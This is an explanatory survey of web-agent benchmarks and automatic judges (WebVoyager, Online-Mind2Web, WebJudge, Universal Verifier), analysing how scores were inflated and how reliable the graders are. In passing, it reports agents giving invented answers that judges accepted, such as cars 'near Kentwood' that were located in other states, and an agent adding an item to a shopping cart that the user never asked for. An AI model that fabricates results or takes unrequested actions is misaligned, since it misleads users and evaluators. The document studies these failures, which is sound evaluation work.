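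VentureBeat's *The rise of browser-use agents* ranked three agents in early 2025, with Browser Use at 89 percent, Proxy at 88 and Operator at 87. It described WebVoyager as a test of 643 tasks, though none of the three scores covers all of them. The article included a caveat only for Browser Use's score, noting that the project had altered the benchmark's code "according to our needs", a phrase from the project's own report. It did not mention that OpenAI had removed 35 tasks. Zunic had described Browser Use's changes in the main announcement, while OpenAI had disclosed its own in a separate note.

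The differences would also have been too small to rank the agents even if the tests had been identical. Browser Use led Operator by 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 assuming the two runs were independent.

VentureBeat told readers to be sceptical of the scores because developers can game them, and put more weight on its own trials. Asked for the site's five most popular stories, Operator got stuck scrolling in search of a "most popular" section, while Proxy summarised the five most prominent stories on the home page. Proxy also found an available table at a romantic restaurant in Napa, while Operator picked a restaurant first and then found it was full. These trials show a difference in behaviour that a one-point gap in scores would not, but there were too few to settle which agent is better.

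Companies also calculated their leads in different ways. H Company's claim to beat Computer Use by 29 percent, quoted in TechFinitive's *H releases cloud-based AI agent*, is a relative figure, since 67 is 29 percent more than 52. The 31 percent in Kura AI's headline is the difference in points between 87 and 56. By H Company's method, Kura's lead would be 55 percent. A reader who saw only the headlines would think both agents were about equally far ahead of Computer Use.

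Public rankings and research papers later put most of these scores in one column. Steel.dev does so on its leaderboard, with a warning that small gaps "can reflect setup choices as much as capability". *WebSight* (2025), which presents an agent that works from screenshots, lists Browser Use at 89.1 percent, Computer Use at 77.5, the WebVoyager agent at 57.1 and Operator at 61.0, all as WebVoyager scores. The figure for Operator is probably its result on Online-Mind2Web, a different benchmark. The paper cites it as evidence that web agents are hard to build, even for a company with OpenAI's resources. WebSight's own score, 68 percent, comes from 50 selected tasks and has a standard error of 6.6 points.

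## Online-Mind2Web (2025): a harder live test and lower scores

When Browser Use reported 89 percent on WebVoyager at the end of 2024, many people in the field expected 2025 to be "the year of agents". In a blog post, Xue, Qi and colleagues at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, describe that optimism and explain why they doubted the scores that encouraged it. Their April 2025 paper, *An Illusion of Progress?*, argues that WebVoyager had substantially inflated the results of recent agents. With it they released Online-Mind2Web, a live test they wanted developers to use instead.

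Xue and colleagues give three reasons. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a model wrote most of its tasks, which makes them less varied than real requests. For many of the tasks, an agent can find the answer through a search engine and barely use the site. The automatic judge is less reliable than its published agreement rate of 85.3 percent suggests. On newer agents' attempts at the new tasks, it agreed with people only about 74 percent of the time.

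A lenient judge inflates a score by giving the agent credit for tasks it failed. Easy tasks leave the score accurate, but readers may take 87 percent on simple look-ups to mean that an agent can handle most of what people do online.

### One search and one click

To test how many WebVoyager tasks can be solved by searching, Xue and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple agent that sends one query to Google Search, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is on that page. It never sets a filter or fills in a form. They ran it on 100 tasks spread across the 15 sites and graded the results by hand. It completed 51. The WebVoyager agent had completed 59.1 percent of the full set in 2024.

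The same agent completed 22 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18 percent of the medium ones and 3 percent of the hard ones, which is consistent with counts of 15 of 33, 6 of 34 and 1 of 33.

Both totals are rough, with standard errors of 5.0 and 4.1 points by Miller's formula. The 95 percent intervals run from about 41 to 61 percent for WebVoyager and from 14 to 30 percent for Online-Mind2Web. The gap of 29 points has a standard error of 6.5, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 16 to 42 points. WebVoyager is clearly more open to the shortcut, but the sample is too small to measure the difference precisely.

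The 51 percent also changes how to read Operator's 87. Suppose Operator completed every task that the search agent can solve. Its share of the remaining tasks would then be

(87 − 51) / (100 − 51) ≈ 0.73

Operator's 87 percent on WebVoyager implies that it passed at least 73 percent of the tasks that need more than one search, or at least 67 percent if the search agent's true rate is 61 percent. These are minimums because they assume that Operator passed every searchable task. Both are above the 61.3 percent it scored on Online-Mind2Web, so the search shortcut alone doesn't explain the drop.

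Defenders of WebVoyager could reply that it allowed search on purpose, since its agent could go to Google when it got stuck. WebVoyager included Google Search among its 15 sites partly because it can serve as a starting point for any other website, and it counted a task as complete whether or not the agent's steps were optimal. Under those rules, an answer from Google is legitimate, and a person who wants the price of a protection plan gets it either way.

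This is a good defence of the rules, and it fully applies to some of the 51 tasks the search agent solved. About seven of the 100 sampled tasks probably came from Google Search itself, where searching is the task. But even if the search agent solved all seven, it also solved 44 of the other 93. If one search is enough to solve nearly half of a benchmark, any competent agent will solve those tasks, and differences between agents have to show up in the rest.

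### Building the new tasks

To build their replacement benchmark, Xue and colleagues went back to Mind2Web, whose tasks came from crowdworkers. They drew 650 of its tasks at random and checked them against the live web. Although Mind2Web was less than two years old, 47 percent of the tasks had become impossible or had a recorded path that no longer worked.

*WebCanvas* made a similar check in 2024, about a year after Mind2Web's release, and found that 96 of 780 tasks (12 percent) had expired. The two counts don't give a rate of decay, because *WebCanvas* first excluded tasks that mention dates or times, which expire fastest. It also counted only tasks that no longer applied, while Xue and colleagues included tasks that were still possible by a different route.

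Xue and colleagues removed tasks with vague wording, tasks that had become impossible, and tasks on sites with strong bot protection. The final 300 tasks, on 136 websites, come from four sources:

| Source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Mind2Web, as originally worded | 167 |
| Mind2Web, rewritten to be clear or possible | 24 |
| Mind2Web-Live, the *WebCanvas* team's live version | 34 |
| New tasks on popular websites | 75 |

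Mind2Web-Live itself consists of Mind2Web tasks, so 225 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks come from requests that crowdworkers proposed for the 2023 dataset. One is to calculate the FedEx Ground rate for a three-pound package between two zip codes. The new tasks include finding a driver for a particular Nvidia system, solving the first trending puzzle on a chess site, and making a meme with a frog in the background. WebVoyager leaves out tasks like the last two, which don't end in a written answer.

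Each site has only about two tasks, so the redesign of one website does much less damage to the total than in WebVoyager.

Each task's difficulty rating depends on how many steps a person needed to complete it. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium tasks took six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks took 11 or more. The rating measures only length, so a short task with an awkward slider or calendar still counts as easy.

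The team also promised to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar length on the same website. The change log on Hugging Face's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists 52 changes to 49 tasks between April 2025 and January 2026, including 36 on November 3, 2025. About one in six of the 300 tasks changed within nine months, so scores from different dates may be based on partly different tasks. The team plans to revise the simple tasks once agents approach the maximum score, which could lower scores even if no agent gets worse.

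Replacing tasks can't keep up with websites that start blocking agents. *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks*, a blog post by TinyFish, which sells web agents, explains why the company's own agent failed each of 40 tasks. The site had blocked the agent in 12 cases, and apartments.com accounted for eight of the 40 failures.

### Results for six agents

Xue and colleagues tested six agents on all 300 tasks and had people grade all 1,800 attempts. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E ran on GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps. Anthropic's Computer Use ran in two versions, one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To save money, the team limited the 3.7 version to 50 steps and turned off its extended thinking. Operator ran in OpenAI's remote browser, and the team copied its actions and screenshots from the web interface.

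The table gives success rates in percent. Steel's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has the breakdown by difficulty for the five agents below Operator.

| Agent | All 300 tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3 | 83.1 | 58.0 | 43.2 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
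| Agent-E | 28.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 |

Operator's medium score is calculated by subtraction. It completed 184 tasks in total, including 69 easy ones and 32 hard ones, the latter based on TinyFish's figure of 43 percent. That leaves 83 of the 143 medium tasks.

The last four agents are too close to rank. SeeAct completed 92 tasks and Agent-E 84, a lead of 2.7 percentage points with a standard error of 3.7. A test would need roughly 2,200 tasks to separate two agents this close.

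Comparing the agents task by task is more sensitive, because they all attempted the same 300 tasks. Even so, a lead of eight tasks would be significant at the 5 percent level only if SeeAct and Agent-E got different results on no more than 16 tasks. They very probably differ on many more, since they use different harnesses and each fails about 70 percent of the time. The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State lab behind the benchmark, has published the human verdict on every task, so anyone can check.

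Operator leads Claude Computer Use 3.7 by five points, with a standard error of four, so the lead could be due to chance. Claude completed more of the easy tasks (75 to 69), and Operator completed more of the medium and hard ones.

The four weakest agents barely beat the search agent. They scored six to nine points above its 22 percent, and the standard error of that difference is nearly five points because the search agent tried only 100 tasks. However, Xue and colleagues had told the six agents not to use Google, so these four had to navigate websites to solve tasks that the search agent solved by searching.

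Xue and colleagues emphasise that most recent agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer agents, because only SeeAct's harness is that old. In January 2024 it ran on GPT-4V, but here it ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, as did Browser Use and Agent-E. The result shows that three harnesses did about equally well with the same model and step limit, not that models had stopped improving. Anthropic's agent nearly doubled its score, from 29.0 to 56.3 percent, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

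The first published results left out Claude 3.7, and Operator was then the only agent well above 30 percent. Careerflow, which now grades submissions to the official leaderboard, still describes the study that way on its page *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, although the same page lists two newer agents above 97 percent.

### How Operator succeeded and failed

Operator explored much more than the other agents. Xue and colleagues measured this by comparing an agent's steps with a person's. If Sᵢ is the number of steps the agent took on task i, Ŝᵢ the number the person took, and T the set of tasks the agent completed, the efficiency score is

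E = (1 / |T|) × Σ Sᵢ / Ŝᵢ

summed over the tasks in T. Operator's score was 2.6, so it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. The other agents scored about 1.0. They tended to commit to one approach and got stuck when it failed. Because the formula leaves out failed attempts, each agent's score comes from a different set of tasks. Browser Use, Claude 3.7 and Operator all took almost twice as many steps on the tasks they failed.

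Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person, which comes to 26 steps on a task that takes a person ten. The three GPT-4o agents were limited to 25 steps, so they could not be as persistent on longer tasks. The limit probably lowered Browser Use's score, since it had often exceeded 25 steps in its own WebVoyager test, but it can't be the main cause of the low score. Browser Use completed only 55 percent of the easy tasks, where 25 steps is at least five times what a person needed.

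Operator also used websites more skilfully. It set filters where other agents typed all the conditions into a search box. When asked to compare two Audi models, it used Ctrl+F to search the page for "Compare" and found the site's comparison tool. On Uniqlo's site, it chose blue blazers instead of black by mistake, then noticed the error and corrected the filter.

Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7 percent of Operator's errors, and navigation mistakes for 19.6 percent. In one task, Operator had to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price, but it set the years to 2001 to 2012.

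Whether that counts as a failure depends on the grading standard. In WebVoyager, an agent could set the wrong filter, find a suitable car further down the list and still give a correct answer. On Online-Mind2Web, the graders worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots, and the page on the screen is often the result itself. Xue and colleagues instructed their automatic judge, WebJudge, to accept a filter only if it matches the requested range exactly. This is reasonable when the user has asked for a filtered list, but it means that the two benchmarks differ in what they accept as success, as well as in their tasks.

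### What the drop measures

The drop from the same agents' published WebVoyager scores looks steep. The WebVoyager column uses the developers' own figures, except for Claude, which H Company tested.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89.1 | 30.0 | 59 |
| Agent-E | 73.2 | 28.0 | 45 |
| Operator | 87.0 | 61.3 | 26 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 52 | 29.0 | 23 |

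Harder tasks should lower every score, and they may spread out agents that were bunched near the top of an easy test. They don't readily explain why Browser Use's lead over Claude shrank from 37 points on WebVoyager to one point here. Some of the WebVoyager lead must have come from the test conditions. Browser Use had chosen which tasks to drop and had re-checked only its failures. In the new test it also had fewer steps and probably ran a different version of its software.

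At least three things changed at once for Operator: the tasks were new, people rather than GPT-4o graded the results, and the instructions ruled out Google. The ban on search is partly meant to measure navigation, but the OSU NLP Group also gives a practical reason in its leaderboard rules, which is that agents starting from Google may end up on different websites, some easier than others. A real user would let the agent search, though, so the ban also makes the test less like everyday use. Xue and colleagues didn't run the six agents on WebVoyager under their own rules, or on Online-Mind2Web with search allowed. Either experiment would have helped separate the causes.

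A later result gives a rough idea of their size. Akkil and colleagues repaired the WebVoyager tasks, had people grade Operator's attempts and measured 68.6 percent. If that figure is comparable, the score drops by about 18 of the 26 points without new tasks, and the new tasks and the search ban account for the remaining seven. The comparison is rough because the repairs changed the tasks and OpenAI may have updated Operator between the tests.

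Operator's results by difficulty suggest a larger role for easy tasks. Its 87 percent on WebVoyager is close to its 83 percent on the easy tasks of Online-Mind2Web, which take a person five steps or fewer, so WebVoyager might resemble a test made up of such tasks. The two clues don't fit together well, and the published figures don't show which is closer to the truth. They do support the claim that 87 percent overstated what Operator could do across the web, but they don't justify calling the whole 26-point gap inflation.

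Operator's score of 61.3 percent also depends on the mix of 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks, which the team chose. Equal numbers of each would have given almost the same score, 61.4 percent, but a test with only hard tasks would have given 43 percent.

The team also had an interest in the result, since their blog post lists Mind2Web and SeeAct among their earlier work. They criticised a competing benchmark, proposed a successor to Mind2Web, and found that SeeAct kept up with newer agents. The 25-step limit may have suited SeeAct better than Browser Use, whose own runs were longer. Still, the human verdicts are public, and the best agent in the study was OpenAI's.

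### Benchmarks with similar names

Four benchmarks now share the Mind2Web name, and they measure different things.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (2023) | 2,350 | predicts actions on saved pages | a match with one recorded path |
| Mind2Web-Live (2024) | 542, of which 104 are for testing | carries out Mind2Web tasks on live sites | reaching every required page or setting |
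| Online-Mind2Web (2025) | 300 | carries out old and new tasks on live sites | human graders or an automatic judge |
| Mind2Web 2 (2025) | 130 | researches a question on many sites and writes an answer | a separate checking program for each task |

*WebCanvas* built its Mind2Web-Live dataset from a sample of 780 tasks, removing 96 that had expired and another 142 that were ambiguous or hard to score. It then marked "key nodes" in the remaining tasks, which are steps that every successful route has to pass through. For example, to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, an agent must reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort by popularity. It may filter and sort in either order, so this scoring avoids most of the false failures of the offline test.

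The average Mind2Web-Live task has 4.5 key nodes, and an agent succeeds if it reaches all of them. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 23.1 percent of the test tasks. Many key nodes are web addresses, so a site's redesign can break the scoring, and the team had to repair 18 tasks in three months. Xue and colleagues describe the benchmark as having only around 100 tasks, but that figure covers only the test set.

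*Mind2Web 2* (2025), by Gou, Huang and colleagues, tests agentic search, in which a system reads many websites and writes an answer with links to its sources. Xue is a co-author, but the tasks are new and much longer than Mind2Web's. On a sample of 30 tasks, people visited an average of 110 pages per task.

Each task has its own checking program, which breaks the requirements into small yes-or-no questions and uses a model to answer them. One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. An answer that exceeds the budget scores 0. An answer within the budget with four suitable pieces scores 0.8 for partial completion but still counts as a failure in the success rate.

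Gou and colleagues had a person review 720 of these small checks and found seven real errors, which makes the checks 99 percent accurate. Verdicts on whole tasks may be less accurate, because the average task has 34 checks. If errors were independent, about 28 percent of tasks would contain at least one, though many of those errors wouldn't change the result.

Operator completed 10 percent of the Mind2Web 2 tasks, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a system built for long searches, completed 28 percent. People completed 54 percent of a sample of 30 tasks. They took 18 minutes on average, while Deep Research took eight.

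The OSU NLP Group at first kept the checking programs for 120 of the 130 tasks private so that developers couldn't use them to train their systems. It released all of them in October 2025, according to its *Mind2Web 2* (2025) dataset page. The NeurIPS website also lists the benchmark as *AgentSearchBench*.

Companies don't always use the benchmarks' full names. TinyFish's post calls the 300-task live test "Mind2Web", which is the name of the offline test, where its agent's success rate would be extraordinarily high. Readers can usually tell which benchmark a score comes from by the number of tasks.

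## WebJudge (2025): an automatic judge and its errors

People graded all 1,800 attempts in the first Online-Mind2Web study. Human grading is too slow for everyday development, and fixed checking rules break when a live site changes. A model can do the grading instead, but Xue and colleagues found that existing model judges made too many mistakes, so they built their own, WebJudge.

### What earlier judges got wrong

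Autonomous Evaluation, a method from 2024, gives the judge the list of actions and the last screenshot. If the agent set a price filter on its third step and the last page doesn't show it, the judge can't verify whether the filter worked.

WebVoyager's judge doesn't get the list of the agent's actions, and long attempts can give it too many screenshots to handle. Operator's attempts often had more than 100. The judge also tends to accept the agent's final answer as true. In one task, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, on CarMax. It listed cars "near Kentwood" that included one in Wisconsin and one in California. Xue and colleagues say such false answers are a main reason this judge passes failed attempts. They suspect that this fault also contributed to the high WebVoyager scores of earlier agents such as Browser Use.

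### The three steps

One Online-Mind2Web task is to find the cheapest Samsung or LG monitors between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS display. WebJudge would grade an attempt at it as follows:

1. **Key points.** A model reads only the task and lists its requirements: the two brands, the size range, the resolution, the panel type and the lowest price. The prompt forbids it to add any, but tells it to turn words such as "cheapest" into a demand that the agent use the site's sort function.
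2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it reveals about the key points. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more. A cookie banner would probably drop out, and a results page with the size filter ticked would stay.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and rules the attempt a success or a failure. It never sees the agent's final answer.

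The rules for the verdict are strict about method. Three agents in the study typed the whole monitor request into a search box. That counts as a failure even if the first result is the right monitor, because a search can't guarantee that the results meet every requirement. An agent that sets all the filters correctly succeeds even if it finds no matching monitor.

The second step takes one model call per screenshot, so an attempt with 100 screenshots needs 102 calls in total. Xue and colleagues therefore used screenshot scores from four larger models to train a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do this step. A large model still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so each attempt needs only two calls to it.

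### Agreement with people

The table gives the average percentage agreement with human graders across the agents in the study. GPT-4o and o4-mini are the OpenAI models used as judges.

| Method | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot (Autonomous Evaluation) | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebVoyager's method | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| WebJudge | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| WebJudge-7B, with o4-mini for the other steps | – | 87.0 |

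These rates look better than they are, because most attempts failed. A judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with people 61 percent of the time on average, and 72 percent of the time on Agent-E.

WebJudge-7B was trained on attempts by three of the six agents, which might have inflated its average agreement with human judgments. On the other three, its judgments matched human judgments 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for WebJudge with o4-mini alone, so the improvement isn't limited to agents whose attempts were in its training data.

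Xue and colleagues also sorted Operator's attempts by length. Agreement fell sharply on longer attempts for the two older methods, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

WebJudge's agreement rate was still lower for the strongest agents, Operator and Claude 3.7. With o4-mini, it was 83.7 percent for Operator and 82.3 percent for Claude 3.7, compared with 89.3 percent for Browser Use. Two to three points of each gap exist because chance agreement is lower for an agent that succeeds about half the time. By kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, the judge was less reliable on Operator (0.66) and Claude 3.7 (0.65) than on Browser Use (0.74), but about as reliable as on SeeAct (0.65).

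### False passes and false fails

As with WebVoyager's judge, published figures are enough to separate the attempts that the judge wrongly passed (false passes) from those it wrongly failed (false fails). Let H be the success rate according to people, J the judge's, and A the agreement rate, all in percent. If P is the share of false passes and F the share of false fails, then

P + F = 100 − A

P − F = J − H

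Human evaluators measured a 30.0 percent success rate for Browser Use. WebJudge with GPT-4o measured 40.1 percent and agreed with the human evaluators on 81.4 percent of attempts. False passes and false fails therefore total 18.6 percent of attempts, and false passes exceed false fails by 10.1 points, so about 14.4 percent of attempts are false passes and 4.2 percent are false fails. With o4-mini, WebJudge measured 26.0 percent and agreed with the human evaluators on 89.3 percent of attempts, which gives about 3.4 percent false passes and 7.4 percent false fails.

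The next table repeats the calculation for all six agents. The errors are in percentage points, rounded.

| Agent | People | GPT-4o judge | False passes / fails | o4-mini judge | False passes / fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 39.8 | 11 / 2 | 30.0 | 7 / 8 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 40.1 | 14 / 4 | 26.0 | 3 / 7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 29.0 | 35.8 | 10 / 3 | 24.0 | 4 / 9 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 34.7 | 10 / 4 | 27.0 | 6 / 7 |
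| Claude 3.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 | 12 / 9 | 47.3 | 4 / 13 |
| Operator | 61.3 | 71.8 | 14 / 4 | 58.3 | 7 / 10 |

GPT-4o was lenient with every agent and o4-mini was strict with all of them, although both used the same three steps. On Operator, GPT-4o passed more than a third of the attempts that human graders had marked as failures. The OSU NLP Group now asks everyone who submits automatic scores to keep the agent's own statements out of the list of actions and to use o4-mini, which at least gives all submissions the same kind of error.

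*StructAgent* (2026) reports false passes and false fails separately for a judge built on WebJudge's design. With the open model Qwen3.5-27B, the judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts. It had seven false passes and 14 false fails, so it was strict, like o4-mini.

### Precision and recall on other benchmarks

To see whether WebJudge works beyond its own tasks, Xue and colleagues ran it on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 expert-judged attempts from five web benchmarks. They emphasise precision, the share of attempts passed by the judge that really succeeded. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge passes.

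| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own checking rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0 | 47.8 |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7 | 58.0 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7 | 71.2 |

When WebJudge used o4-mini, the attempts it passed were usually successful, but it marked more than half of the successful attempts as failures. On WebArena tasks, the experts gave Claude 3.7 a success rate of 55.1 percent, while WebJudge gave it 33.3 percent with o4-mini and 52.6 percent with GPT-4o. On these tasks, o4-mini was much further from the human result than GPT-4o, although it had been closer on Online-Mind2Web.

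High precision matters most when a developer uses the judge's passes as training examples, because a false pass means the agent learns from a failed attempt. It seems to matter much less for ranking agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 attempts by phone agents. A judge's precision had no correlation with how well it ranked the agents, while F1, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.90.

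The expert verdicts can also be disputed. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench attempts that the experts had passed and judged eight to be failures, as reported in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*.

### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the browser-hosting company Browserbase, built the Universal Verifier to replace WebJudge. It first writes a list of scoring criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then scores every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, whereas WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task. Next it grades the criteria twice, with and without the screenshots, which helps reveal claims that only the agent's own text supports and that may have been invented.

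The system also looks for side effects the user didn't ask for. In one case the user asked to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent added the part to the shopping cart.

WebJudge gives a process score for how well the agent worked and a separate outcome verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can earn full marks for process but fail on outcome.

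To test it, Browserbase's annotators labelled 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The rates below use their outcome labels.

| Judge | Failures it passed | Successes it failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's method, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

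The rates imply that people accepted about 17 of the 106 attempts, WebJudge with o4-mini about 51 and the Universal Verifier about 19. Giving WebJudge the newer model made it stricter but raised kappa only slightly.

WebJudge with o4-mini was too strict in the study by Xue and colleagues and far too lenient in this one. A likely reason is that the two studies defined success differently. Xue's graders worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots, while Rosset's graders asked whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which includes getting the answer. In one attempt, Fara-7B opened the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. WebJudge doesn't see the answer, so invented claims in it can't mislead the judge, but it also can't detect when the answer is wrong or missing.

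The Universal Verifier's advantage may also be somewhat inflated. The annotators first graded the attempts on their own, then saw the verifier's reasoning and could revise their grades. They changed about one outcome verdict in six, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Kappa between the annotators and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Some of the changes were clearly right. One annotator had passed an attempt to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, until the verifier's reasoning showed that a cheaper one was still visible in the results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the annotators saw none from WebJudge. The table probably uses the later labels, since the verifier rejected 62 percent of the attempts that the annotators passed in the first round and 35 percent of those they passed in the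 second.

Rosset and colleagues then used the verifier to re-grade whole benchmark runs. These are success rates in percent:

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0 | 48.6 |
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6 | 71.0 |

The verifier rejects some successful attempts, so the true success rates may lie between the columns. On WebVoyager, GPT-5's lead over the small agent grows from 16 points under the benchmark's own judge to 33 under the verifier, because the benchmark's judge passed more failed attempts by the small agent than by GPT-5.

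### Evidence beyond screenshots

Some newer judges use evidence that a screenshot may not contain. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes NavEval, which records the requests the browser sends to the website. When an agent sets a filter, the request often contains the exact values, even if they have since scrolled out of view. NavEval removes irrelevant requests and gives the rest to a model, along with the task, the actions and the last screenshot.

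On Online-Mind2Web attempts by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, NavEval agreed with people 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 87.0 percent for WebJudge with o4-mini. Some of that gap comes from the model, since NavEval ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the new tasks in *WebRetriever*, both judges ran on that model, and NavEval still agreed with people more often, at 91.2 percent compared with 81.0 percent. But NavEval requires the tester to control the browser to record its traffic, which wasn't possible with Operator.

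A checker that reads the software's state directly can be more accurate than a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on computer software, such a checker agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge agreed on 95. Testers can use this kind of checker only with software they run themselves.

Another approach is to let the judge act, for example by opening pages to check a claim. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, warns that this adds cost, delay and new errors. The judge may check the wrong claim or misread what it finds.

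More elaborate judges aren't always more accurate. Wang, Gu and colleagues wrote a plain prompt that gives a model up to 48 screenshots in order. On their set of attempts at phone tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the model, this simple judge was right 90.8 percent of the time and WebJudge 87.6 percent, and WebJudge used 20 times as many tokens. WebJudge-7B, which was trained only on websites, was right 76.3 percent of the time, less often than any of the 30 judges in the main comparison.

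### Good scores, misleading comparisons

WebJudge with o4-mini differed from the human success rate by only 3.8 points on average. But it was off by 0.7 points for SeeAct and 9.0 for Claude 3.7, and such uneven errors distort comparisons. Human graders put Operator five points ahead of Claude 3.7, while the judge put it 11 points ahead because it wrongly failed more of Claude's attempts and wrongly passed more of Operator's.

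The order of the four agents that scored near 30 percent also depends on the judge. Browser Use came second under human grading, first under GPT-4o and last under WebJudge-7B. With o4-mini as the judge, Agent-E rose from last to second. The differences between these agents were too small to mean much even with human graders, so the changes in order do little harm unless someone publishes the order as a ranking. In the phone study, the choice of judge moved agents by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24 agent-benchmark pairs.

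The question put to the judge also affects the measured gap between agents. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had a model twice judge the same 300 pairs of attempts by Claude 3.7 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL. Claude led by 8.33 points when they asked whether each attempt had probably succeeded, but by 1.33 when they asked whether the record supported success. The evidence was inconclusive for more of Claude's attempts than Qwen's.

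Correcting each agent's score separately can make the comparison between agents less accurate. In one of the paper's tests, the judge scored Qwen 6.50 points too low and Claude 5.83 too low, so Claude's lead was wrong by only 0.67 points. After calibration, Qwen was 1.52 points too low and Claude 5.37 too high. Both scores were more accurate, but the lead was now wrong by 6.89 points.

Their remedy is to have people grade both agents on a random sample of tasks and use the judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample. The estimated lead is

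lead = Y + β (Z − Zₛ)

where Y is the lead according to people in the sample, Zₛ the judge's lead in the same sample and Z the judge's lead over all tasks. The weight β reflects how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. Suppose people find a lead of 16 points in the sample. The judge finds 14 there but only eight over all tasks, which suggests that the sample happened to favour the leader. With β = 0.5, the estimate falls to 16 + 0.5 × (8 − 14) = 13 points.

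With 50 task pairs (100 attempts for people to grade), the correction reduced the mean squared error by 17 to 37 percent compared with human grades alone. It also raised the share of samples that identified the better agent from 41 percent to about 48 to 62 percent. Even with the correction, 50 pairs often failed to show which agent was ahead, although Claude led by almost 11 points in the human grades.

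## Emergence WebVoyager (2026): an audit and a repaired task set

Even with a perfect judge, WebVoyager scores are reliable only if the tasks are clear and the test conditions are known. Akkil and colleagues, at the company behind Agent-E, checked both. Two annotators independently read all 643 tasks, and the team compared how earlier developers had run them. The team found 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how developers run and report the test. They then built a repaired version, Emergence WebVoyager, and tested Operator on it. Operator completed 68.6 percent of the tasks, compared with the 87 percent OpenAI had reported.

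### Flaws in the tasks

The table shows how the team fixed an example of each of four flaws.

| Flaw | Original task | Repaired task |
|---|---|---|
| No required website | Find a four-star vegetarian lasagna with zucchini | The same, on Allrecipes |
| "Book" where the task means "find" | Book a hotel with a pool near the Louvre for March 3–5, 2024 | Find such a hotel on Booking, for dates set at the time of the test |
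| Fixed dates | Search for a hotel in Bali for January 1–4, 2024 | The same on Booking, from 20 to 24 days after the test date |
| Answer depends on the time of day | Find locksmiths in Texas City that are open now, but not 24 hours | The same on Google Maps, with "open at 10 a.m." |

WebVoyager starts the agent on a particular website but doesn't require it to stay there. An agent that can't find the lasagna recipe on Allrecipes can look on another site or search Google, so two agents can pass the same task with very different amounts of work. In the repaired version, an agent fails if it completes the task on the wrong site. Akkil and colleagues argue that this suits companies, which often limit agents to approved websites. It matches personal use less well, since someone who wants a lasagna recipe rarely cares which site it comes from.

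An agent that takes "book" literally may look for a login or payment page, and a grader who takes it literally will fail an agent that only finds a hotel.

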